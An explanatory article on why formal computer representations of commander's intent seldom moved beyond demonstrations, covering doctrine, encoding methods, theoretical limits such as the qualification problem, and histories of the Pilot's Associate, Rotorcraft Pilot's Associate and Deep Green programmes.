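# Why formal representations of commander's intent rarely reached fielded military systems

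## What a formal representation of intent is, and what counts as fielding one

Commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose, its most important tasks, and what the situation should look like when it ends. Officers include it in their orders so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. Since the 1980s, researchers in several countries have tried to put such statements into a form that computers can act on, for use in training simulations, planning software, cockpit assistants and robots. Most of this work ended in demonstrations and exercises, and very little of it became equipment that ordinary units use. The reasons are still in dispute.

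### Intent and mission command

The idea is much older than computers. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the nineteenth century, knew that he could not reliably foresee an operation beyond the first contact with the enemy, so he issued orders that gave the task and the reason for it and left the method to the subordinate (Straight, *Commander's Intent*). The Germans called this *Auftragstaktik*, and in English it became mission command. The US Army's 2019 manual defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralizes execution appropriate to the situation" (quoted in Stenson and Crisco, 2019, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*). NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command. Practice varies a good deal between armies that profess it (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human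 Command*).

Mission command depends on intent, and is impossible without it according to Australian doctrine quoted by Hepworth and colleagues. But armed forces differ somewhat on what a statement of intent should contain. In Australian doctrine, it consists of purpose, method and end state. In the US Army field manual of the 2000s, it consisted of an expanded purpose, key tasks and an end state. *Commander's Intent Defined*, by Ettore, a Marine captain, sets out the version approved by the Marine Corps University, in which only the end state is compulsory (for one's own force, the enemy and the terrain) and the purpose is optional. Ettore also warned officers against filling in the elements like a form ("It is a statement, not a format"), which is sound advice for a lieutenant but makes intent harder to represent in software.

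### Why a machine would need the purpose as well as the task

In one of Ettore's sample statements, a unit must block the enemy north of a road so that Company C can move freely to its objective. If Company C takes a different road, a platoon leader who knows the purpose will probably shift to cover the new route. A machine that received only the task will keep blocking the enemy north of the old road and report that the task is going well. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* describes the purpose as the lasting part of a mission and the tasks as subject to change as the situation develops.

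However, a machine can use a statement of purpose only if its software has real choices to make. *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) contrasts a unit that can plan for itself, which needs only the name of its task, with a robot that cannot, which needs the action broken down into steps it can execute directly. Telling that robot the purpose of its task would achieve nothing. The case for encoding intent therefore gets stronger as machines become more autonomous.

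In the early 2000s almost none of this reached computers as data. Tolk, Hieb and colleagues (2005), in *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability*, observed that orders were still more prose than data, and that the most important parts were very often in free text. They proposed a battle management language, an unambiguous notation for orders and reports that staffs, simulations and robots could share. They described it as a "digitized commander's intent", but a footnote defines that phrase unusually broadly, as everything an executing system needs in order to understand what a commander wants, including ordinary task orders. The paragraph of the order headed "Commander's Intent" would stay in free text. Developers could therefore truthfully say they had digitised intent without having formalised any statement of intent in the doctrinal sense.

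### Forms of representation, from message fields to logic

A formal representation of intent is intent written in a notation with fixed syntax and meaning, so that software can reason with it. A paragraph of ordinary prose in an electronic message does not qualify. Several kinds of notation do, and they differ in how much work it takes to encode intent and how much the software can then do with it.

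Message fields are the simplest formal representation of intent. The usual fields are the "five Ws": who is doing what, where, when and why. Software can sort messages in this form, draw them on a map and pass them to a simulator.

A formal representation can also include if-then rules, which let software respond to foreseen events without asking anyone. Tolk and colleagues propose a decision matrix in which each entry means "when in this process and that event occurs, start this other process". In their example, an artillery unit is answering one call for fire when a second arrives, so it compares their priorities and answers the higher one first. Air-defence systems use rules of this general type.

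A goal or task graph records which tasks serve which ends. In a 2009 model by Gustavsson of the Swedish defence company Saab (*An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*), an order describes actions, actions cause effects, and effects produce the end state. If an action fails, software can follow the links to its intended effect and search for another action that would cause that effect.

A grammar consists of a vocabulary and production rules that determine which combinations of terms form a legal sentence. Hieb and Schade (2007) worked on a grammar for military orders, including the expression of intent. Software with a grammar can parse a well-formed order that nobody has written before and reject one that is not well formed. Hieb and Schade saw the difficulty as making the language unambiguous enough for automatic processing but expressive enough to convey a commander's goals. These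 requirements conflict because much of the expressive power of ordinary prose comes from leaving things open.

Logic, the most demanding form, gives each term a definition from which software can draw inferences, so a program can test whether a condition holds or whether two orders contradict each other. James Allen published a calculus for time in 1983, with basic relations such as "before", "meets", "overlaps" and "during", and similar systems exist for regions of space. Military judgements are harder to define. Tolk and colleagues give the example of a supply situation that is good enough to attack. A computer needs a threshold for that, but the fuel required depends on terrain, weather and the type of operation, and the ammunition depends on the enemy and on how well trained one's own soldiers are. Even a shared term can mislead, because one system may define the "success" of a breakthrough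 by the forces remaining in the objective area and another by the ratio of combat power at the end.

Real systems mix these forms. A grammar may generate five-W records, and a rule may refer to a node in a graph. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) uses a more recent and simpler form, representing intent as a set of goals and a set of constraints.

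### One end state in three encodings

Gustavsson's slides give a small example of what happens in translation. A brigade is to secure the Swedish harbour of Oxelösund and the nearby airport of Skavsta, where its sea and air transport will arrive. The end state is a list of conditions that ends with "etc." In plain language, the listed conditions are roughly that the harbour works and friendly ships can use it without risk from sea, air or ground; that the airport works, friendly aircraft can use it, and direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars cannot affect it; and that at least one main supply route is open between the two.

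As a five-field record, one task arising from this might look as follows:

```
Who:    mechanised infantry company
What:   disrupt enemy company
Where:  Skavsta airport (X18 Y63)
When:   from Date-Time-5
Why:    keep the airport usable
```

A staff officer would understand this at once, but a program would have trouble with the third field, "where", and more trouble with the fifth, "why". Tolk and colleagues point out that a bare "where" may mean the place where the actor is or the place where the action happens. Here it could also mean the place that needs protecting, which may be some kilometres from the mortars. The program can store and display the "why" phrase, but nothing in the record defines "usable", so the program cannot determine whether the company's efforts are helping. The record also omits the harbour, which would need a record of its own, and there is no field to state which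 of the two places matters more if the brigade can hold only one.

The second encoding is a set of rules. Gustavsson takes one desired effect, suppressing mortar fire, and lists actions that could bring it about, each with a likelihood of success:

| Action against the enemy company | By a mechanised infantry company | By two Gripen fighter aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
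| Divert | 40% | 10% |

A program that picks the highest figure will send the aircraft. Gustavsson then adds "expressives", which describe the commander's style on matters such as risk-taking, ethics and the use of force. If the commander prefers low violence, the program discards "destroy", and the best remaining option is for the infantry to disrupt the enemy, at 60%, which is thirty percentage points lower. Expressives are a clever addition because they cover a part of intent that task lists usually miss. But they are crude, since the notation has no way to record how much extra danger to the airport the commander would accept to reduce violence.

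The rules also don't include the reason for having them. A firefight across the runway could suppress the mortars but close the airport, and it would still be a success by the rule's measure. If the threat turned out to be sabotage of the fuel tanks, no rule would match. Somebody must supply a percentage for every combination of unit, action and target, and revise it when conditions change.

The third version drops actions and states a condition that software can test. Gustavsson encodes the airport's part of the end state as three labelled statements, which amount to this:

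```
From Date-Time-5 onward:
  the airport at Skavsta is operational
  AND air assets at Skavsta are operational
  AND there is no report of mortar fire at Skavsta
```

This is a real improvement on the record and the rules, because the brigade may take any action that makes the three lines true and change its plan as often as it likes. But the encoding omits direct fire and missiles, which the prose includes. That may only reflect the size of a slide, and two more lines would fix it. A more serious problem is that the encoding requires only that nobody has *reported* mortar fire, whereas the prose requires that mortars *cannot* affect the airport. The encoded condition would hold even if an enemy battery were within range, waiting for the first transport aircraft.

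One could repair it with a stricter formula:

```
For every time t from Date-Time-5 onward:
  for every enemy weapon w:     NOT can_hit(w, Skavsta, t)
  and for at least one route r: open(r, Oxelösund, Skavsta, t)
```

The last line represents the supply route correctly, which a record naming one particular route could not. But to evaluate `can_hit`, the program needs the position, range and ammunition of every enemy weapon. No army has all that information, so the only version that software can check is weaker than what the commander meant. Neither formula includes the reason the brigade wants an airport. If the brigade gained control of a better one forty kilometres away, a human subordinate would at least ask whether Skavsta was still worth fighting for.

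### Four levels of maturity

A system said to "work" or be "in use" may be at any of four levels of use, and only the last, regular service, counts as fielding. In a demonstration, the developers run the system themselves on a scenario they have chosen. In an exercise, soldiers or staff officers use it in a training event, and no real operation depends on it. In limited deployment, some units use it on real duty, for a trial period or as an urgent purchase, without permanent support arrangements. In regular service, ordinary units train on it and use it in operations, a standing budget pays for its upkeep, and it stays in use after the people who championed it leave.

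The American prototype of the battle management language, which its developers demonstrated in 2003, sits at the first level. So does the work in Gustavsson's doctoral thesis, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*. The thesis concludes with a series of demonstrations in existing command systems and simulators, which showed that software could represent, exchange, display and execute a form of intent. The host systems may well have been in service at the time, but that does not make the representation of intent, which was added for the demonstrations, equally mature.

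A product that reaches regular service with only task fields, and the intent paragraph attached as text, counts as a fielded formal order. That is useful, but it isn't fielded formal intent. Any verdict on a system must therefore include both the level it reached and the form of intent it contained.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

The first possible explanation is the labor of knowledge engineering, which involves drawing out what experts know and encoding it by hand. If this labor is the main obstacle, formal representations of intent should have been adopted first where the body of knowledge is small and stable, and making encoding easier should lead to adoption. The second prediction has recently become testable. For instance, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a planning system that would use text analysis to extract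 the intent of the two commanders above a unit from their written orders, without hand-coding the orders.

A different problem is brittleness, a sharp drop in performance outside the situations that the designers encoded. If brittleness is the obstacle, systems should do well on prepared scenarios and poorly when an evaluator changes the scenario without warning. Systems in service should also cluster in settings where the range of possible events is narrow. Brittleness is especially damaging here because intent is meant to guide subordinates, human or otherwise, when the plan has failed, and a representation that works only while events go as expected is of little use to them then.

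Alternatively, perhaps the software was good enough but commanders did not want to give it authority. Mission command rests on trust between people. When Hepworth and colleagues asked whether a machine could meet its principles, they answered "Yes and No" for several, depending on context. If reluctance to delegate is the cause, we would expect commanders to accept software that advises but refuse software that acts, even when both perform equally well. Better accuracy would change their minds only slowly, and official rules would require a human decision at the points where a formal statement of intent would have let the machine proceed alone.

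If the obstacle is certification, an authority's formal finding that a system is safe and fit for a stated use, projects should do well in trials and then stall at approval. Uses that need little or no safety approval, such as training simulations, should go ahead sooner than uses in cockpits and weapons. Learned models, whose behaviour comes from training data, would help less than under the first explanation, because an approving authority cannot inspect them rule by rule.

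The last possible explanation is that nobody with a budget had enough reason to buy such a system. Staff officers can already explain their intent to one another in plain language, and a shared notation is of little use to the first army that adopts it. If so, we would expect projects to end when their research funding ends, whatever their results. We would also expect adoption where a single buyer benefits without waiting for partners, or where a higher authority makes the standard compulsory.

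Some of these predictions overlap. Success in training simulators, for example, would fit both the certification and incentive explanations. Cost and brittleness are hard to separate because an army can pay for more rules to make a system somewhat less brittle. Projects may also meet the obstacles in sequence, in which case removing the first would produce no visible change because projects would stop at the second. Continued failure after encoding became cheap would therefore show that cost was not the only barrier, though it could still have been one. Procurement takes years, so it is too early to conclude much from a short delay.

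This account relies on an incomplete public record. Some systems are classified, so the gap between research and fielded systems may be smaller than it looks. Failures often go unpublished, and much of the literature on demonstrations comes from the people who built the system, which makes the technology look better than it was. These biases do not cancel out, because the first affects estimates of how much armed forces have fielded and the second affects judgments of how well it worked. When a programme disappears from the literature after a promising demonstration, it may have failed, run out of money or become classified, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

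## Theory: why intent is hard to write down completely

Researchers can test most of the five explanations only against programme records, which are patchy. Brittleness is an exception, because there are general arguments for expecting it in any formal representation of intent. These arguments are sound, but several prove less than they seem to.

### Exceptions without end

A pilot who is about to land should, as a rule, lower the landing gear. *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a 1990 report for NASA by Rouse and Hammer, lists nine complications that a program would have to allow for in order to judge whether a pilot was moving the gear lever, which has only two positions, for a sensible reason. Pilots with damaged engines may keep the wheels up until the last moment, since lowering them could rule out a second attempt at landing. Pilots whose hydraulics are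 starting to fail may lower the wheels early, while they still can. If two of the wheels will not lock, it may be best to retract them all and land on the belly, and after some malfunctions the pilot should eject. It is also possible that only a sensor has failed.

This is an instance of the qualification problem, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named in the 1970s. No finite list of conditions covers every exception to a rule about the real world, partly because exceptions have exceptions. For example, lowering the landing gear early is sensible if the hydraulics are failing, unless the aircraft is flying so fast that the air will tear off the gear doors. Exceptions are even harder to list for a battle than for a designed mechanism like landing gear, because the enemy is actively looking for cases that nobody wrote down.

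But the qualification problem shows only that a list will have gaps, not how often events will fall into them. A rule that fails on one landing in a hundred thousand is incomplete but still well worth having. A program also doesn't have to check every conceivable exception before it acts. Like people, it can assume that things are normal until it has evidence that they are not, and logicians have developed formal systems for this kind of reasoning, called default reasoning. But somebody must decide in advance what counts as evidence. Rouse and Hammer point out that a program with no representation of the circuit behind the gear light will mistake a fault in that circuit for unlocked wheels, and will do so "confidently". So we should expect failures without warning, at a rate that depends on how varied the setting is.

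### How fast the cases multiply

A plan may depend on several conditions, such as the bridge standing, the radio working, and the reserve having arrived. If each condition can hold or fail independently of the others, *n* conditions produce 2ⁿ possible situations, and each added condition doubles the total.

| Yes-or-no conditions | All combinations | Checks if conditions matter only in pairs |
|---|---|---|
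| 10 | 1,024 | 180 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 760 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,740 |

An officer who spent one minute on each combination of twenty conditions would need almost nine working years. But checking every combination is necessary only if every condition can change the significance of every other, which is rarely true. If conditions matter only in pairs, twenty of them make 190 pairs with four combinations each, and the officer would finish in two days. Rouse and Hammer think that relatively few real phenomena depend on as many as ten inputs, and that evaluators can often capture the main effects and the simpler interactions by testing against only a portion of reality.

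It is hard to know which interactions one can safely ignore. Rouse and Hammer studied the Pilot's Associate, an experimental assistant for fighter pilots, whose software treated attack and defence separately. When an enemy fired a missile that homes on radar, the software zoomed the central display in on that threat, and the pilot lost sight of his own missile. He needed to see both because switching off his radar would defeat the enemy's missile, but he could not do so until his own missile had begun to guide itself.

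### Gaps as in a contract

Economists study a version of this problem in contracts, which they call incomplete if they do not specify what the parties must do in every eventuality. Parties leave gaps because they cannot foresee everything, because a clause for a remote event costs more to draft than it is worth, and because a court could not verify some conditions. The same reasons apply to military orders. A staff may have only hours to write one, and nobody can fully verify some conditions, such as the Swedish brigade's requirement that no mortar be able to affect its airport.

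Incomplete contracts work because there is some way to decide what they leave out. Courts fill gaps with the customs of the trade. Oliver Hart and other economists have stressed the right to decide matters the contract doesn't cover, which normally belongs to whoever owns the asset in question. Under mission command, the subordinate has that right, and the commander's stated purpose guides its use. Software designers have to decide beforehand whether the program will stop, ask, or follow some default in a case the encoding doesn't cover. If they don't, which of these it does will be an accident of how it was written.

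The comparison is imperfect. Much of the economic theory concerns parties with conflicting interests, each of whom may exploit a gap, whereas a planning program does not bargain for its own advantage. On the other hand, two firms in the same trade share many customs, as do two officers of the same regiment, while a hand-coded program has only the customs its programmers wrote into it.

### What commanders write and what they leave out

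How much do commanders leave to custom? In the early 1990s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues examined 35 statements of intent that US Army officers had written during brigade and battalion exercises. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, describes the method. Working with seven experienced officers, Klein's group arrived at a list of seven elements, which Klein called slots:

- the purpose of the mission, meaning the higher-level goals it serves
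- the mission objective, with a picture of the desired outcome
- the sequence of the plan
- the rationale for the plan
- key decisions that may come up
- anti-goals, meaning outcomes to avoid
- constraints and other considerations

Klein then divided each statement into short blocks of text, one idea to a block, and assigned every block to a slot.

Of the 35 statements, 34 described the desired outcome. Only eight gave the higher purpose, although the US Army expected its commanders to understand the plan two levels up. Anti-goals appeared least often. The sequence of the plan took up more than a third of the text, which Klein thought excessive because the plan appears elsewhere in the order.

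The officers mostly wrote down steps and end states, which are the easiest parts of intent to encode because they fit naturally into a task graph. They mostly left out the purpose, which a subordinate needs when the plan has failed. A better notation would not have solved this, because 27 of the 35 statements gave no higher purpose to translate into logic.

The figure of eight may be unusually low. Klein suspected that the exercise was responsible, because it included no division or corps activity and so gave the officers little higher purpose to report. Stewart suggests instead that commanders who leave their subordinates little latitude have little reason to explain the context to them. In a survey of 76 Australian officers, purpose ranked third in importance out of eight elements (the survey split Klein's second slot in two). However, the survey recorded what officers think they should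 write, whereas Klein looked at what they did write. The result for anti-goals is better supported. The Australian officers also rated them last, and when researchers asked 103 British personnel to come up with their own categories, none was equivalent to anti-goals.

Officers have good reason to be brief. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian researchers whose work Stewart draws on, divide intent into an explicit part, which the commander states, and a much larger implicit part, which is left unstated for convenience and which everyone is expected to understand. They compare intent to an iceberg. In their view, intent defines a set of acceptable solutions, and nobody can fully describe even the end state.

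Not everyone treats intent as a set, though. Stewart found that some researchers asked whether a subordinate's response stayed within the commander's bounds, while others asked whether it matched the commander's own solution. This difference affects how to interpret the experiments on misread intent, and also how to evaluate software. A program that finds an unexpected but acceptable route to the objective meets the first standard and fails the second, so its developers need to know which one the customer has in mind.

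This evidence shows that commanders, when left to themselves, don't state their full intent because their readers already know most of the rest, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't state more.

### Ten limits and one pilot

Perhaps developers should get experts to spell out the background at length instead of relying on short statements. The builders of the Pilot's Associate did roughly this by encoding a graph in which rules link a pilot's actions to the plans that might explain them, and those plans to goals. Raising the landing gear, for example, had four possible explanations: a climb, an abandoned landing, a belly landing, or a second try at getting the wheels to lock.

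Rouse and Hammer, who had helped to build this knowledge base, distinguish ten ways in which such a model can fall short. Four concern the model itself:

| Limit | Meaning | Landing-gear example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | A relationship is missing | No link between a faulty light circuit and a false warning |
| Inaccurate | The fit to reality is poor | The altitude threshold for lowering the gear is somewhat off |
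| Incompatible | The representation does not suit the inputs or the use | Altitude is the test, but the runway is on a plateau |
| Incorrect | The fit is very bad | The model treats the gear as a simple pendulum |

The other six concern the model's inputs and outputs. Inputs may take values that nobody anticipated, relevant inputs may be missing, and irrelevant ones may be present. Outputs can have the same three faults.

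They then looked for these limits in the part of the Pilot's Associate that chose what to display. A retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 flying hours sat in a simulator and watched a recorded mission in which four fighters escorted eight fighter-bombers to an enemy airbase. They used a recording because the live system ran several times slower than real time. The pilot objected whenever a display seemed wrong, and in 37 minutes they identified 22 problems.

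The knowledge base held more than 500 information requirements, each with five to ten parameters, and Rouse and Hammer found only one wrong value. Nearly all the other limits they found involved things that the knowledge base did not represent at all. For instance, it had no way to express that the pilot needed to know where certain friendly aircraft were. Rouse and Hammer had planned to trace each error back through the graph to a faulty link, but usually there was none.

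One would expect this pattern if the qualification problem matters in practice. But the evidence comes from a single pilot and a single scenario, and the 22 include repeats, an ordinary bug and two entries that Rouse and Hammer attribute to a lack of training. They had reason to understate the faults, because they were testing their own work, and reason to overstate them, because they were proposing a software tool for finding such faults. They call modelling limits unavoidable, but the experiment could not establish this, because most of the 22 look fixable one at a time. It does show how much an expert user can notice within an hour that careful builders missed. A planned test may not reveal such gaps either, because its designers are unlikely to include a situation that has not occurred to them.

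### The case for formal languages

Hieb and Schade are more optimistic. In *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*, they argue that a language for orders can be both unambiguous and highly expressive if it has a formal grammar based on linguistic principles. They chose Lexical Functional Grammar, a theory that linguists developed for natural languages, and emphasise its principles of completeness and coherence. A sentence is complete if it fills every role its verb requires, and coherent if it contains only roles the verb allows. An order to "escort" that names nobody to escort is incomplete, and software can reject it. Hieb and Schade think such a language can convey more than a data model like the one a multinational interoperability programme had developed for command systems.

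They are probably right about expressiveness. A good grammar can have a place for any exception that somebody has thought of. But completeness in the linguist's sense is a property of sentences, and an order can fill every role and still omit the fact that the commander would rather lose the bridge than the reserve. A grammar might help more with the omissions that Klein found. If it had made the higher purpose compulsory, it would have rejected 27 of the 35 statements. The writers might then have added something useful, or just enough to get past the parser.

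Even if every representation of intent is incomplete, it may still be usable, just as firms use incomplete contracts every day. A program could act only while certain listed assumptions hold, and call for help when one fails. An unforeseen event would then do less harm, provided it violated at least one of those assumptions.

A program that asks for help whenever one of its assumptions fails may interrupt people often. Suppose it relies on twenty assumptions, each of which holds 95% of the time, independently of the others. All twenty hold together only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so the program would ask for help in nearly two cases out of three. If each assumption holds 99% of the time, it would ask in about 18% of cases. That rate would be acceptable for a staff planning next week's supply convoys, but not for a robot whose radio the enemy is jamming or a missile defence with seconds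 to respond. The value of a partial representation therefore depends heavily on how stable the setting is and on whether anyone is available to answer.

### What carries over to learned models

A language model has learned from its training text that aircraft need fuel and that a firefight on a runway closes it, so nobody has to encode these facts one by one to handle exceptions. It can also suggest a plausible purpose for an order that states none. This removes much of the labour that made hand-coded systems narrow.

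Fitting a model to data does not remove these limits. Rouse and Hammer meant their argument to cover models fitted to data as well as those built by hand. Any sample of data is finite, and two different models may fit it equally well. The number of input combinations also still limits testing, and learned models make this problem worse in one respect. An evaluator can read a hand-written rule to see which inputs it uses, and so which interactions to skip, but this is much harder with a learned model.

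More training also cannot teach a model to recover intent that neither the order nor the situation reveals. Two commanders could write identical orders even though, if the bridge fell, one would want to press on and the other would want to save the force. A model that receives only the order and the situation will respond to both orders in the same way, apart from chance variation, so even a sensible response will be wrong for one of the commanders.

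The same is true of a human stranger. A subordinate who has served under the commander for a year does better because he has more context, and developers can give a model more context too, such as earlier orders or records of past decisions. They can also have it produce a back-brief, a restatement of the order that lets the commander correct misunderstandings. That would expose a wrong guess about the bridge if the back-brief mentions the bridge.

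## Programme histories: cockpit associates and planning aids that ended as demonstrations

Every formal representation of intent is incomplete, but armed forces buy plenty of imperfect equipment, so incompleteness alone does not explain why these systems were rarely fielded. The other reasons have to be found in the histories of individual programmes. Three American programmes had substantial funding and an intended customer: the Pilot's Associate for fighter aircraft, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for helicopters, and Deep Green for brigade headquarters. The two cockpit programmes set out to build associate systems, meaning software that tracks what a crew is trying to do and offers suitable help without waiting for detailed commands.

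### Pilot's Associate

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that he could sell general computing research to Congress, so he built the proposal around three military applications, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought it rather foolish to promise particular products from research that nobody had done yet. One of the promised products was a "virtual crew member" for combat aircraft, which would monitor the aircraft's systems and the enemy, revise the mission plan, suggest tactics and obey spoken commands. McCoy, an engineer at McDonnell Aircraft, said such software would have to infer the pilot's intent because fighter pilots have too little time and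 too much to do to explain it.

The software consisted of five expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. Sheila Banks, the Air Force's chief engineer on the project, and Carl Lizza, its programme manager, describe them in *Pilot's Associate* (1991). Two assessed the outside world and the aircraft, two planned tactics and the mission, and one dealt with the pilot. This last system decoded the pilot's actions, and an "intent inferencer" tried to explain them as steps in a known plan. If it succeeded, the software chose displays to suit that plan. Actions it could not explain went to an error monitor, which looked for a mistake that might account for them. This design risks treating a sensible but unforeseen action as a mistake.

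When Lockheed's team first connected its five expert systems, they exchanged data correctly, but each followed its own strategy and the pilot got conflicting advice. The team's remedy was the plan and goal graph, which Rouse and Hammer helped to build and later tested. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, credit the graph with giving every component the same goals and the same picture of what the pilot was doing. The system therefore needed a formal representation of intent to coordinate its components, apart from what that representation offered the pilot.

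The Pilot's Associate programme ran from 1986 to 1992, according to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009). DARPA awarded Lockheed $13.2 million for an air-to-air version and McDonnell $8.8 million for an air-to-ground version. Each company agreed to pay half the development cost because it expected an advantage in bidding for the Advanced Tactical Fighter, the Air Force's next big aircraft contract.

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the mission changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The Air Force was still pleased, and asked for something that could go into aircraft within three years. Another demonstration in November 1989 used less perfect sensor data and faster code, but by about 1991 it was clear that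 the system would not reach the cockpit.

Edward Gliatti of the Air Force's Wright Laboratories reviewed a NATO symposium for AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991). He wrote that the pilot aids presented there, including the Pilot's Associate, existed only in laboratory simulations and lacked the real-time electronics they would need in an aircraft. Lockheed's own team described the Pilot's Associate as a series of "technology demonstrations" in AGARD's *Knowledge Based Functions in Aerospace Systems*. The programme stayed at the lowest level of the maturity scale used here.

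Participants disagree about whether the project succeeded. David S., Lockheed's technical lead, remembers in *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality* (2013) that Air Force pilots praised the final demonstration, and he concludes, "We changed the face of combat." Brachman and his co-authors, who worked in DARPA's computing office, write that the project did not succeed. Both accounts could be accurate, since pilots can admire a demonstration of a system that is never fielded.

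The best evidence on causes comes from Banks and Lizza, who wrote, in a passage that Good Science Project quotes, that the programme often needed technology that did not exist. Methods for reasoning under uncertainty, modelling pilots and developing the software were too immature, and the lack of ways to verify a knowledge-based system was "quickly becoming a program issue". Brachman and colleagues add that the software had no general method of geometric reasoning, such as recognising a manoeuvre and projecting where it would put the aircraft. That is a grave weakness in a tactical adviser. Gliatti wanted faster processors, and better verification so that developers could prove their systems worked and sell them to users.

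These people knew the programme well, but research managers also have a reason to favour the explanation that "the technology was not ready", because it is an argument for more research. At least one item on the list, slow computers, was a temporary problem. If processor speed doubles every eighteen months, a sixfold shortfall disappears in about four years. DARPA's planners had expected small computers to be fast enough by 1993, and Good Science Project judges that computing progressed as they expected. Slow computers may explain why the Air Force did not install the system in 1991, but not why it didn't do so later.

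The host aircraft, the Advanced Tactical Fighter, became the F-22, which the Air Force declared operational in 2005, according to Code One's *F-22 Milestones, Part 1*. Lockheed, which had built the most advanced associate, also led the team that won the aircraft contract in 1991. The award itself may have hurt the associate, because Lockheed no longer needed to impress anyone in the competition and McDonnell, on the losing side, had nothing left to win. The dates fit, but this is a guess, and the reason is not on Banks and Lizza's list.

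The programme's ideas outlived it. Honeywell's *Abnormal Situation Management* set out a plan to apply them to industrial control rooms. Seventeen years after the programme ended, *A UAV Pilot's Associate* recommended them for the pilots of unmanned aircraft.

### Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

*Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate* (Merkel, 1987) discussed a version for helicopters. The Army took up the idea in the 1990s, with Boeing as the prime contractor. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes the aim as letting the crew of an attack or scout helicopter attend to all the relevant information and nothing else, without adding to their workload.

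Helicopter operations suited hand-coded knowledge fairly well. The Army had worked out detailed procedures and trained crews to fall back on them, so most crew tasks had a name and a usual order. Boeing's team put these tasks into a task network, with alternative ways of performing each one. Somebody prepared a version of the network for each mission before take-off. In flight, the crew's actions and outside events switched tasks on and off.

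In Miller's example, a crew is flying towards an area it must reconnoitre, and the active task is "Ingress". If the sensors detect an enemy, the network activates "Actions on Contact" automatically. But no sensor on the aircraft can detect rifle fire, so the Crew Intent Estimator compares the crew's behaviour (evasive turns, the weapon swinging round, certain radio calls) with stored templates. If the pattern matches, the software infers that the crew is reacting to an enemy the sensors have not detected, activates the same task, and replaces navigation symbols on the map with threat symbols.

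The crew could check these guesses on four small lighted buttons, which showed the current mission context and the top-priority task of the pilot, the copilot and the software. The pilot could press a button to correct a wrong inference. This was a back-brief a few words long, and a better safeguard than anything in the paper designs for machine-readable orders. But it covered only tasks. Miller's description of the network includes nothing that recorded why a reconnaissance mattered to the brigade, so the software could detect that the crew had left the plan but not whether leaving it served the commander's purpose.

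The five-year contract was worth $80 million, more than three times what DARPA had awarded for the fighter version. Miller called it the Army's largest research and development commitment at the time. But when crews flew full missions in the simulator in early 1998, intent estimation worked only for Actions on Contact. The function that would have divided tasks between crew and software was missing for lack of time and money.

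The flights were also delayed. Miller's paper gives July 1998 as the start of flight demonstrations. The first flight, in a modified Apache Longbow, took place that October, and Boeing (1998) then scheduled the full demonstrations for January and February 1999. They took place in July and August of that year, at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Boeing (1999) counted more than 91 successful sorties in two months of testing and more than 44 demonstration flights.

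This programme got much further than the Pilot's Associate, since its software ran in a real aircraft. But flight hours are weak evidence about intent. According to FlightGlobal, the first flight tested how the special cockpit worked with the aircraft and included flying sideways and backwards. The later flights count as demonstrations, since they were for visiting officials and journalists as well as engineers, and used a prototype that the contractor maintained.

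The Army's reasons for going no further are poorly documented. Boeing (1999) said in July of that year that the technology was still in development and needed more tests before fielding. Miller and Boeing were writing before the outcome was known, so they could not explain it. Dislike among users is an unlikely reason, because the eight pilots in the simulator study rated most of the display functions well and chose to leave them switched on.

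The cancellation of a host aircraft only partly explains why the associate ended as a demonstration. Boeing had named several aircraft that might carry it, including the Apache Longbow, the RAH-66 Comanche scout helicopter and the Joint Strike Fighter. The Comanche would have suited a system designed around the scout and attack mission, but the Army did not cancel it until 2004, more than four years after the flights at Yuma. The Joint Strike Fighter entered service as the F-35, and the Apache, in which the associate had flown, stayed in service throughout.

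### Deep Green

DARPA's Deep Green was designed for headquarters rather than the cockpit. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, had served in an infantry brigade's headquarters and seen events overturn plans before anyone could carry them out. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, he defined surprise as the point in a battle when a commander has run out of options, and said he wanted software that would make this rare. Commanders would come up with the options, and the software would work out where they might lead.

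A commander would draw a plan on a screen while talking through it, as officers do with a paper map. A component called Commander's Associate would turn the drawing and speech into a course of action for a brigade and fill in the details. Another, Blitzkrieg, would simulate combinations of all sides' options to generate many possible futures. A third, Crystal Ball, would compare these futures with reports from the real operation, discard those that had become improbable, and prompt the commander for new options where a likely future had too few.

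The number of possible futures grows quickly. If two sides have three options each, there are nine pairings. If each pairing leads to four engagements in a row, and each engagement can end in three ways, there are 81 possible sequences per pairing and 729 futures in total. Surdu argued for using a computer because no staff can keep that many in mind.

The software would have needed the commander's intent to interpret the sketch. An arrow that ends at a bridge may mean that the unit should seize the bridge, threaten it, or draw the enemy towards it. Surdu said a pilot project had shown that software could recognise sketches, but that making it understand the plan behind the symbols remained a major hurdle. Intent would also have mattered later. According to the solicitation in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, Crystal Ball was to score each future for its value as well as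 its likelihood, and the value depends on preferences that commanders often leave unstated.

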